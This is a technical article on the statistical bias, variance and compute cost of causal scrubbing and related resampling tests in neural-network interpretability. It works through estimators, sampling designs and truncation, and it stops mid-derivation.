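# The statistical cost and bias of recursive resampling estimators in interpretability

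## What a recursive resampling test estimates

A recursive resampling test checks an explanation of which parts of a neural network matter for some behaviour and what each part computes. A program replaces the network's internal values with values computed on other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference, then measures how much of the behaviour remains. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe trained networks as algorithms that people can follow. The best-known one is causal scrubbing, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

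The program picks its replacements at random, so the score is an average over random draws. There are usually far too many combinations to try them all, so researchers run the procedure some number of times and take the mean. The resulting score is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an average by random sampling. How far it can be from the true value depends first on which average it estimates.

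### Resampling an activation

A network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate values called activations. A computational graph represents this calculation as nodes, which are functions, and edges, which carry values from one node to the next. One network has many such graphs, because a researcher can treat a whole layer as a single node or split it into smaller components.

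To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it (overwrite its activation) and observe the output. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a dataset, and resampling ablation with the activation the network computes on another input drawn at random from the dataset. Redwood Research preferred resampling because a component should count as unimportant if its activations carry no information relevant to the task, even though later layers may need those activations to have their usual size and spread. Resampling keeps the usual distribution of activations but breaks their connection with the right answer. Redwood argued that zeros and means push the network into unfamiliar states, shift measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation the network may rely on.

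Not everyone accepts this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to validate its circuits, the small subnetworks that are supposed to carry out a task. It argues that unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. It also concedes that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The choice of replacement rule matters because it changes the quantity being estimated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that alter the outcome and that researchers often leave implicit.

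### The form of a hypothesis

Let $f(x)$ be the behaviour under study on input $x$. Most often $f$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse, and $x$ includes the correct label. A causal scrubbing hypothesis about $f$ is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the network, loss included. It must give the same output as $f$ on every input in the dataset.
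- $I$ is the interpretation graph, the small computation that the network carries out according to the hypothesis.
- $c$ is a correspondence that assigns each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have the matching edge.

Nodes of $G$ that match nothing in $I$ count as unimportant. The correspondence doesn't specify how to translate a value in $I$ into an activation in $G$. For each matched pair of nodes, the test checks the weaker claim that inputs in the same equivalence class are interchangeable at the node in $G$, as they should be under the hypothesis. Two inputs are in the same equivalence class if the node in $I$ takes the same value on both. To test a claim about how the network encodes a feature, Redwood Research rewrites $G$ by splitting an activation into the part that the claim predicts and a remainder, which is treated as unimportant.

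### The algorithm on a small example

Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D computes whether at least one of those two answers is yes. Under the same hypothesis, the third number and another node, C, which also feeds D, do not matter.

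This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. One replaces an important activation with its value on an equivalent input. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so A's activation on either input can replace its activation on the other. The same is true of D, but not of B, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. The other kind replaces anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C's activation or the second and third numbers as inputs to A, with its value on any input.

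Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output. One run could go as follows, with further inputs invented for the purpose:

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7, True). Its label stays in place for computing the loss.
2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. Suppose the draw gives (8, 0, 4, True).
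3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4, True) about the first number, say (4, 1, 9, True). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4, True) about the second number, say (2, 3, 5, False).
4. For C, draw any input at all, say (1, 2, 6, False).
5. Feed A the first number of its own input and take the other two from one random input, (7, 7, 2, True), so that A runs on 4, 7, 2. Build B's input in the same way from (2, 3, 5, False) and a random (0, 5, 8, True), so that B runs on 0, 3, 8.
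6. Compute D from the three resulting activations, and the loss from D and the label True.

If the hypothesis is right, A's activation represents yes, B's no and D's yes, and the loss stays low. B's answer differs from its answer on the reference input, whose second number was 6. This is allowed because each draw has to agree only with the input one level up, and D's answer is still yes. The input (8, 0, 4, True) never enters the network and only constrains the draws for A and B. Six other inputs supply the numbers and the label for this run.

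In pseudocode, with `node` standing for an interpretation node and its match in the network:

```
scrub(node, ref):
    if node is an input: return ref
    other = random input from the dataset
    for each parent p of node in the network:
        if p matches an interpretation node q that feeds node:
            new = random input on which q has the same value as on ref
            value[p] = scrub(q, new)
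        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on other
    return the result of applying node's function to value

estimate = mean of scrub(output, x) over many random inputs x
```

Each important parent of a node gets its own random input, while all the unimportant parents share one. Redwood Research chose the sharing rule because the result would otherwise depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, an attention layer drawn as one node would receive one random input, while the same layer drawn as twelve heads would receive twelve.

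### One input for every path

The program can feed different inputs to A and B because it treats every route through the network separately. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a compact formula for this. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

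The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own name produces the treeified graph, in which every path has its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

$G_T$ returns the network's output when its four arguments are equal, and otherwise returns what the network would produce if different paths had received different inputs. Causal scrubbing's recursion visits this tree one path at a time without ever building it explicitly, and its running time can grow exponentially with depth.

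The estimated quantity now has a short definition. Write $f_T$ for the treeified behaviour, $n$ for the number of paths, $D$ for the dataset distribution and $\tilde D$ for the joint distribution of the $n$ inputs that the recursion produces. The scrubbed expectation is

$$E_{\text{scrub}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_1,\dots,x_n)\sim \tilde D}\,\big[f_T(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big]$$

The network's ordinary average has the same form, except that one input drawn from $D$ fills all $n$ places. Causal scrubbing compares these two averages.

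Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues characterise $\tilde D$ without an algorithm in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of Redwood's work. The values arriving together at each interpretation node must have the same joint distribution as they would if a single dataset input fed the whole tree. In the example, if the first number exceeds 3 and the second does not on a fifth of the dataset, then D must receive that combination in a fifth of the runs. Many distributions over $n$ inputs satisfy this requirement, and the theorem is that $\tilde D$ is the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Scrubbing therefore keeps the correlations specified by the hypothesis and adds no others.

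The proof has two steps. First, every input the recursion draws follows the dataset distribution. The reference input does, and so does a random member of its equivalence class, because each class is drawn in proportion to its size and its members are then equally likely. Second, once the value at a node is fixed, the draws beneath it are independent of the draws on every other branch, and any dependence between them would lower the entropy.

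The following consequence of the first of these steps is our own derivation, not a published result. Each path, taken alone, receives ordinary data. If the behaviour were a sum of separate contributions from the paths, its expectation would therefore be the same under every hypothesis, and scrubbing could not reject any of them. All of the test's power comes from interactions between paths, including the interaction between the prediction and the label inside the loss.

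The sharing rule is also part of the definition, because drawing more or fewer inputs independently changes the true value as well as the scatter of the estimates around it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe three nodes that all compute the same function and a later node that takes their mean. If the three share a random input, the mean is a value the network could produce on real data. If they receive independent inputs, the mean may be a value that no real input would produce, and its variance is a third as large. Redwood Research warns that this drop in variance can make a wrong hypothesis look more accurate, for instance when the variation was noise that hurt the network's performance.

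Path patching and interchange interventions differ from causal scrubbing in how they handle paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version of path patching treeifies the network but uses only two inputs, a reference for the important paths and a counterfactual for all the rest. They call it a special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claims about equivalence classes. An earlier version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) isolates a route between chosen components by freezing other components at their original values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalises interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would take on another input. These interventions work on the ordinary graph, so every later component that uses the variable receives the same replacement.

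### Percentage of loss recovered

A raw scrubbed loss is hard to read without knowing the scale. Chan and colleagues therefore place it between two reference points, the loss of the intact model and the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs:

$$\%\ \text{loss recovered} = 100 \cdot \frac{L_{\text{scrub}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.20, the model with shuffled labels 2.20 and the scrubbed model 0.70. The hypothesis then recovers 100 × (0.70 − 2.20) / (0.20 − 2.20) = 75%. A score of 0% corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. This baseline is easy to beat, because confident predictions scored against shuffled labels have a higher loss than predictions that ignore the input and spread probability across the labels.

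The result can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Chan and colleagues consider it useful for comparing losses but not very meaningful as a fraction. A large denominator can also inflate it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that in their own similar ratio, a very confident network makes the baseline loss so high that even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%.

### Error in the estimate

The estimand is the quantity being estimated, here the scrubbed expectation. It is a single number once the network, hypothesis, dataset and sampling rule are fixed. An estimator is a procedure for approximating that number, and an estimate is the value the procedure gives when applied once. The standard estimator is the mean over many runs, where a run is one complete pass of the recursion.

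An estimator's bias is the difference between its average result, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and the estimand. Its variance is the average squared distance of its results from their average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance of its results from the estimand, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

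Suppose the scrubbed loss of 0.70 from the example above is the true value, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of 100 independent runs then has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of loss recovered if the two reference losses are known exactly. Suppose also that a shortcut uses a hundredth of the compute per run and has the same scatter, but gives 0.66 on average.

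| Estimator | Runs | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Shortcut | 100 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0041 |
| Shortcut | 10,000 | −0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |

With the compute needed for 100 full runs, a researcher can do 10,000 shortcut runs and get an estimate that is closer to the true value on average. But the remaining error is almost all bias, which more shortcut runs will not remove. The standard error does not include this bias, so it will be small and can make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

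Results can vary between inputs because the effect itself varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the causal effect of a single connection as an estimand and computes it exactly for each input in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With a faster method based on gradients, it exceeded the mean in many cases, and that extra variation came from the estimator.

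### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

Even a perfect estimate of the scrubbed expectation would not settle whether the explanation is good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give two reasons why path patching can fail to reject a false hypothesis. First, a small sample can miss rare inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly, a problem that more samples would fix. Second, effects on different inputs can cancel out. If scrubbing raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the difference between the expected losses is zero, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to zero.

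Causal scrubbing as published compares average losses, so it has this weakness, which *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* examines. A commenter on that post suggested averaging the absolute difference on each example instead. Path patching already has a measure of this kind, the average unexplained effect. Switching to such a measure changes the estimand, so a score of one kind is little help in judging the precision of the other.

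A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out too little. If every node of the interpretation graph holds the entire input, and no input occurs twice, each equivalence class has one member and scrubbing changes nothing. The score is then 100% with no sampling error, but the researcher has learned nothing about the mechanism. Redwood Research lists subtler cases. Two features that always occur together in the dataset give the same equivalence classes, so the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis may also overstate how much a heuristic contributes if it leaves out a component that suppresses that heuristic.

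Some months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote in the comments that he had been wrong to think he could interpret the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He was unsure what quantity the scores estimate. He proposed judging explanations by how useful they are in other tasks, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail, and keeping the scrubbing score as a target when searching for explanations.

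## Bias and variance when each recursive call draws one sample

The scrubbed expectation is a nested average. Each reference input has an average over the inputs that can replace it one level down, each of those has an average over the inputs below it, and so on to the bottom of the network. Nested averages can be hard to estimate because an error in an inner average can bias the outer one, and reducing that error takes many samples at every level. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem at any depth because the published algorithm never computes an inner average.

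In the pseudocode above, the program draws one input and makes one recursive call for each important parent, and no call repeats its draws or averages their results. Each run therefore produces one loss, and the program averages these losses only after the last run. In Redwood Research's study of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, one run of the most detailed hypothesis combines up to 51 different inputs, so 100 runs can use up to 5,100 inputs but give only 100 observations.

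### Why the mean is unbiased

Let $Y$ be the loss from one run, $U_0$ its reference input, and $U_k$ the set of inputs that the program draws at level $k$ of the recursion, down to the deepest level $d$. These draws determine $Y$ completely. Now set $V_d = Y$ and work upwards, averaging over one level of draws at a time:

$$V_{k-1} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V_k \mid U_0,\dots,U_{k-1}\,], \qquad k = d,\dots,1$$

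By the law of iterated expectations, the average of a conditional average is the overall average, so $V_{k-1}$ has the same mean as $V_k$. Repeating this at every level gives $\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[V_{d-1}] = \dots = \mathbb{E}[V_0]$. Here $V_0$ is the average loss for a given reference input over all the replacements the hypothesis permits, and its mean over reference inputs is the scrubbed expectation. Drawing one sample per call therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that expectation.

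For $N$ independent runs with mean loss $\bar Y$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y] = E_{\text{scrub}}(h), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{N}$$

Both equations hold at any depth and for any number of runs. We derived the proof ourselves, but it follows almost directly from Redwood Research's definition of the scrubbed expectation as the expectation over samples from the algorithm.

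The network's non-linear layers introduce no bias here because each run applies them to a single sampled activation. Suppose a node squares its input, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its output is then 0 or 4, with an expectation of 2, and the mean over many runs approaches 2. Bias arises only if the program averages activations before squaring them, which a later section covers.

The result assumes a fixed dataset, independent runs, and draws that are uniform within each equivalence class. Drawing inputs at random until one matches satisfies the last condition. Reusing activations across runs would correlate their losses. If the dataset is a small sample, more runs will not remove the resulting sampling error. The result also holds for the percentage of loss recovered when the researcher knows the other two losses exactly, because the percentage is then a linear function of the scrubbed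 loss.

The pseudocode in the earlier draft by Chan and colleagues differs from the published version in one argument, and code that followed it would give an unbiased estimate of a different quantity. The draft draws each replacement to agree with the reference at the current node, whereas the published version requires agreement at the parent whose activation the program is about to replace. Under the draft's rule, node A in the three-number example could receive an input beginning (2, 6) and node B one beginning (6, 2). Each input has a number above 3 among its first two, as the draft's rule requires, but A and B would both output no, and node D would receive a combination that never occurs with a yes on real data. The difference looks like a slip, since the draft's own theorem rules out such combinations.

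### The linear special case

The general theory of such problems comes from Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, who study quantities of the form

$$I = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\,g\big(y,\ \mathbb{E}_{z\mid y}[\phi(y,z)]\big)\,\big]$$

A nested Monte Carlo estimator draws many values of $y$ and, for each one, several values of $z$. It averages $\phi$ over the $z$'s and applies $g$ to the result. For most non-linear $g$ the estimate is biased, and it converges only if the number of inner samples grows along with the number of outer ones. If $g$ is linear in its second argument, however, it can move inside the inner expectation:

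$$I = \mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{E}_{z\mid y}\big[\,g(y,\phi(y,z))\,\big]$$

This is a single expectation over pairs $(y,z)$, so one $z$ for each $y$ is enough, and the error shrinks at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. Rainforth and colleagues present this rearrangement as well known, and add that it can collapse repeated nesting one layer at a time.

Causal scrubbing fits the linear case at every level. Let $y$ be all the draws down to some level, $z$ the draws below it, and $\phi$ the loss of the completed run. The outer function is $g(y,v) = v$, which returns the inner average unchanged. Applying the rearrangement once per level leaves an ordinary expectation. This identification is ours; Rainforth and colleagues do not discuss interpretability.

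For smooth non-linear problems with $d$ levels of nesting and $T$ samples in total, the best rate that Rainforth and colleagues obtain is a mean squared error proportional to $T^{-2/(d+2)}$, compared with $T^{-1}$ for ordinary Monte Carlo. At three levels, halving the typical error would take 32 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. In *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, Kouye and Mazo (2024) separate the error of a nested estimator into a variance that falls with the number of outer samples and a squared bias that depends only on the number of inner samples. For the scrubbed expectation, the squared bias is zero even with one inner sample, so recursion by itself does not cause the slow rates.

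Depth still affects the estimate through the compute each run needs and the variance of a single run, but this variance need not grow with depth. If $f$ is accuracy, every run scores 0 or 1, so the variance cannot exceed 0.25, and 1,000 runs give a standard error of at most 0.016 at any depth. Log loss is unbounded, so a few runs in which the scrubbed network puts very low probability on the correct answer can account for most of the variance.

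### Variation between and within reference inputs

Two runs can give different losses because they start from different reference inputs or draw different replacements for the same input. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* identifies two similar sources of variance in a component's importance score, the sampling of inputs and the sampling of perturbations. It also notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty with the circuits they find.

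With $X$ for the reference input, the law of total variance separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)}_{B} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{W}$$

$B$ (for "between", and unrelated to node B above) is the variance of the average scrubbed loss from one reference input to another. $W$ (for "within") is the variance among runs that share a reference input, averaged over reference inputs. If a researcher draws $n$ reference inputs independently and does $K$ runs on each, the variance of the overall mean is

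$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for tests of language models, with questions in place of reference inputs and repeated answers in place of runs. We applied the decomposition to causal scrubbing ourselves.

For example, suppose every run has a loss of 0 or 4. A quarter of the runs give 4 on half of the reference inputs, and three quarters do on the other half. The average losses for the two halves are 1 and 3, so $B = 1$. The variance within either half is 3, so $W = 3$, and the single-run variance is 4.

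How large $B$ is relative to $W$ depends partly on the hypothesis. A reference input influences the rest of its run only through values in the interpretation graph. In the three-number example, these are the label and whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. All reference inputs that agree on both have the same expected scrubbed loss, so $B$ is the variance between at most four group averages, however varied the dataset is. The rest of the variance, $W$, comes from the draws beneath the reference. There are many of these draws because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit that the hypothesis picks out. But $W$ is zero if every input is alone in its equivalence class and the hypothesis treats nothing as unimportant.

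Published measurements give only indirect guidance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that circuits that match the model well on average can score very differently on individual inputs. They argue that the worst scores often come from how the metric is defined rather than from a defect in the circuit, which suggests that $B$ can change a good deal with the choice of $f$. For benchmark questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when comparing two models, the variance within questions is usually larger than the variance between them. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to varying answers. But Wang only measured whether answers were correct, and scrubbed losses may behave differently.

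A researcher can instead measure $B$ and $W$ in a pilot with at least two runs on each of a few hundred reference inputs. Let $s_i^2$ be the sample variance of the $K$ runs on input $i$, with divisor $K-1$, and $\bar Y_i$ their mean. Then

$$\hat W = \text{average of } s_i^2, \qquad \hat B = \text{variance of the } \bar Y_i \;-\; \frac{\hat W}{K}$$

The subtraction is necessary because the $\bar Y_i$ would differ even if every reference input had the same expected loss. Without it, a pilot with four runs per input would estimate $B$ at about 1.75 in the example with $B = 1$ and $W = 3$, and adding more reference inputs would not remove this bias. Wang tested an equivalent correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate of the between-question variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Miller recommends estimating the two variances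 from data with many answers per question, but the correction makes that less important.

### How many runs per reference input

For a fixed total number of runs, it is best to use a new reference input every time. With $B = 1$, $W = 3$ and 1,000 runs, the formula gives:

| Reference inputs | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.084 |
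| 100 | 10 | 0.114 |

Getting down to 0.063 with four runs on each input would take about 440 reference inputs and 1,750 runs.

Miller's advice to sample several answers per question is consistent with this because he holds the number of questions fixed. In one of his examples, going from one answer per question to two reduces the variance by a third but doubles the total number of answers. If the total stays fixed and the number of questions halves, the same change raises the variance by a third. Sampling repeatedly makes sense when questions are scarce or expensive, as they often are in benchmarks.

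To allow for expense, let $c_0$ be the cost of obtaining a reference input and $c_1$ the cost of a run. A budget $C$ pays for $n = C/(c_0 + Kc_1)$ reference inputs, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{(B + W/K)(c_0 + K c_1)}{C} = \frac{B c_0 + W c_1 + B c_1 K + W c_0/K}{C}$$

Only the last two terms of the numerator depend on $K$. One rises with $K$ and the other falls, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

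$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W c_0}{B c_1}}$$

$K$ must be a whole number of at least 1. A second run on each input lowers the variance for a fixed budget only if $c_0/c_1$ exceeds $2B/W$, which is two thirds in the example. When $c_0$ is negligible, one run per reference input is best. When $c_0/c_1 = 12$, the formula gives $K^* = 6$, and the variance is about half the variance with single runs on the same budget.

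We derived the formula for causal scrubbing, but medical statisticians have long used an equivalent one to choose the number of patients per cluster in a trial. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to repeated measurements on one person. With a cost of 60 per subject and 10 per measurement, the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. The total cost is 8,400 with four measurements per subject, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one. Because the total changes little near the optimum, rough values of $B$ and $W$ are good enough.

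In causal scrubbing, $c_0$ is usually small because the dataset already exists and picking an input from it takes almost no compute. Even if $c_0$ includes running the intact network once on the reference input, one run of a deep recursion can take many times as much compute. $c_0$ is larger when someone has to write or label each reference input by hand.

A researcher who uses several runs per input should compute the mean for each input and then the standard error across those means. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. In the design with 250 reference inputs and four runs on each, pooling would give a standard error of about 0.063 when the true value is 0.084. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids this mistake in an ablation experiment with five episodes per question. It computes confidence intervals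 with a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws whole questions at random, rather than single episodes.

For a fixed dataset, the researcher can also eliminate $B$ from the error. If the dataset has only 250 inputs and the researcher does four runs on each, the choice of reference inputs is no longer random, so the variance is $W/1{,}000$ and the standard error is 0.055. In a larger dataset, reference inputs fall into groups with the same expected loss, as in the three-number example, and giving each group its exact share of the runs has the same effect. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. We suggest using it here, though the smaller standard error covers only the random draws, not the choice of dataset.

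### Comparing intact and scrubbed runs on the same input

The question behind a scrubbing experiment is usually how much worse the scrubbed network does than the intact one. Let $M$ be the intact network's loss on the reference input $X$. In a paired comparison, the researcher computes $Y - M$ for each run and averages the differences. In an unpaired comparison, the two losses come from separate random inputs. Both give unbiased estimates of the difference in average loss. With $n$ reference inputs and one run on each, their variances are

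$$\text{unpaired: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(M)}{n} \qquad\quad \text{paired: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(M) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,M)}{n}$$

Pairing lowers the variance when the covariance is positive, meaning that inputs with a high intact loss also tend to have a high scrubbed loss. Since $X$ determines $M$, the random replacements contribute nothing to this covariance, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X], M)$. Miller obtains the corresponding result for two language models, where pairing helps to the extent that both tend to do poorly on the same questions. Pairing does not change $W$, which only more runs will reduce. Wang illustrates the combination of pairing and more runs with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Averaging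 over many answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

Scrubbing experiments have a third option, because the intact network takes little compute to run. One pass over a fixed dataset gives the network's exact average loss on it, which the researcher can subtract from the mean scrubbed loss. The variance is then $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. Pairing gives a lower variance only if the covariance exceeds half of $\mathrm{Var}(M)$. We calculated the following standard errors assuming $B = 1$, $W = 3$, $\mathrm{Var}(M) = 1$ and 1,000 reference inputs with one run on each.

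| Correlation between $M$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ | Unpaired | Exact intact average | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| −0.3 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.075 |

A coarse hypothesis tends to make the covariance small. All reference inputs in a group have the same expected scrubbed loss, so the covariance reflects only differences between groups in the average intact loss. If the intact network has the same average loss on every group, the covariance is zero, and subtracting $M$ run by run only adds noise. The covariance can also be negative, because the intact network may do best on inputs where it relies on a mechanism that the hypothesis leaves out, and scrubbing would do the most damage on those inputs.

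When the exact intact average $\mu_M$ is available, a researcher can subtract $\beta(M - \mu_M)$ from each scrubbed loss, with $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,M)/\mathrm{Var}(M)$, instead of choosing between the last two columns. This standard technique, called a control variate, reduces the variance to $\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,M)^2/\mathrm{Var}(M)\big)/n$, which is never larger than the variance of either column's estimator. In the first row the gain over pairing is negligible, and in the second the standard error falls from 0.066 to just under 0.063. Estimating $\beta$ from the same runs introduces a slight bias, which can be avoided by estimating it from a separate pilot.

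A paired design should change only the intervention. In the capitulation experiment, the same code generates both arms, with the ablation on in one and off in the other. The ablation also alters the model's answers to the initial questions, so the comparison keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in both arms. This makes the arms comparable, but it changes the estimand to an average over those questions.

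Pairing also affects the choice of $K$, because $B$ in the formula for $K^*$ is replaced by the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X] - M$ across reference inputs. At a correlation of 0.8 this variance is 0.4, and a second run on each input becomes worthwhile once $c_0$ exceeds about 0.27 of $c_1$, compared with 0.67 before. The intact pass now counts towards $c_0$, so two runs per reference input can be the better design for a shallow hypothesis, where a run takes little more compute than two or three intact passes.

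## The cost of following every path, and of stopping early

The formula for the best number of runs per reference input assumes the compute per run is known. That compute depends mainly on how many paths the hypothesis contains, because the recursion follows each path separately. If two components both read from a third, the program scrubs the third twice, on different random inputs, and repeats all the computation beneath it.

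A reader raised this problem in the comments on Redwood Research's original post. One of the method's authors confirmed that a run visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output, so the number of visits can be exponential in the size of the interpretation graph. The author added that there had been several efforts to fix this.

### Counting the paths

A transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths through the whole network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13 options per layer.

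A hypothesis reaches this upper case if it gives every head its own node and treats every connection between heads as important. A head in layer $l$ then has $13^{12-l}$ paths to the output, and summing over all 144 heads gives 13¹² − 1 visits per run. An ordinary pass through the network evaluates each head only once, so at a million heads per second it would take a fraction of a millisecond, while one run of causal scrubbing would take about nine months. The count rises further if the hypothesis splits a head's input into the query, key and value it computes, as Redwood's hypotheses about induction heads do. Each layer then has 37 options, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths.

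Published hypotheses are much smaller. The parenthesis hypothesis has 51 inputs: four for each of two heads, 42 for a third head, and one for everything else. The third head has 42 because it reads 42 positions in the sequence, so most of the total comes from the hypothesis's width and very little from its depth.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because there are exponentially many paths and each needs part of a forward pass. The paper's own method, ACDC, searches for circuits using only hypotheses in which a path either matters or doesn't. These are quick to test because they have no equivalence classes to resample from. All the paths that matter carry the same reference input, so the program can compute each component once and reuse the result for every path that needs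 it. This restriction means ACDC can't test claims about what information a component represents.

Researchers can test such claims with less computation in two ways. They can store and reuse scrubbed activations, which a later section covers, or they can stop the recursion before it reaches the input.

### What a truncated run estimates

The output is at depth 0, the nodes that feed it are at depth 1, and so on down to the full depth $L$ of the hypothesis. A run with truncation depth $d$ draws inputs as usual down to depth $d$, then uses each node's unmodified activation on the input drawn for it. Let $Y_d$ be the resulting loss. $Y_0$ is the intact network's loss on the reference input, and $Y_L$ is the loss from a full run.

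In the three-number example, stopping at depth 1 means computing D normally on (8, 0, 4, True) and comparing the result with the reference label. Stopping at depth 2 means computing A on (4, 1, 9, True), B on (2, 3, 5, False) and C on (1, 2, 6, False), then computing D from those three activations. Only the full run also mixes the numbers that go into A and B.

Stopping early can save a lot of computation. In the 12-layer network, the number of chains of $j$ heads that end at the output is $\binom{12}{j}12^j$, which is 144 for one head, 9,504 for two and 380,160 for three. A run that stops at depth 2 therefore needs about 9,500 partial passes to compute the heads at that depth, which is slow but possible.

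A truncated run is also a complete run of a less specific hypothesis. To construct this hypothesis, which we call $h_d$, merge each node at depth $d$ with everything upstream of it, so that the merged node reads the whole input directly. Scrubbing then changes nothing beneath such a node, because each input is alone in its equivalence class. The unbiasedness result for full runs then applies without change:

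$$\mathbb{E}[Y_d] = E_{\text{scrub}}(h_d)$$

We derived this ourselves, but Redwood Research already tests hypotheses of the same form. Its first hypothesis about the parenthesis checker has only five nodes, and the node for one head in the last layer also contains all the computation in the two layers before it. Skip connections mean that a head can occur at several depths in the tree, but this isn't a problem because Redwood Research lets a researcher duplicate a node in the network's graph and treat each copy differently.

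So a truncated score is a sound estimate of how well $h_d$ does. It is a biased estimate for the full hypothesis $h$, which permits further swaps. Write $m_\ell = \mathbb{E}[Y_\ell - Y_{\ell-1}]$ for the average change in loss when the recursion goes from depth $\ell-1$ to depth $\ell$. All the intermediate terms cancel when these changes are added, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_d] - E_{\text{scrub}}(h) = -\sum_{\ell=d+1}^{L} m_\ell$$

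The bias is minus the sum of the corrections that the truncated run omits.

### The size and sign of the bias

We can bound the bias if the network can't amplify small changes too much. Suppose that each node is Lipschitz in each input with constant $K$, meaning that moving one input by a distance $\delta$ moves the node's output by at most $K\delta$. Suppose also that each node has at most $b$ parents, and that a swap at depth $\ell$ moves an activation by a distance $s_\ell$ on average.

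Now compare a run that stops at depth $\ell$ with one that stops at depth $\ell-1$ and uses the same draws up to that point. The two runs differ only in the activations at depth $\ell$. There are at most $b^\ell$ of them, and each difference passes through $\ell$ nodes on its way to the loss, growing by a factor of at most $K$ at each. Therefore

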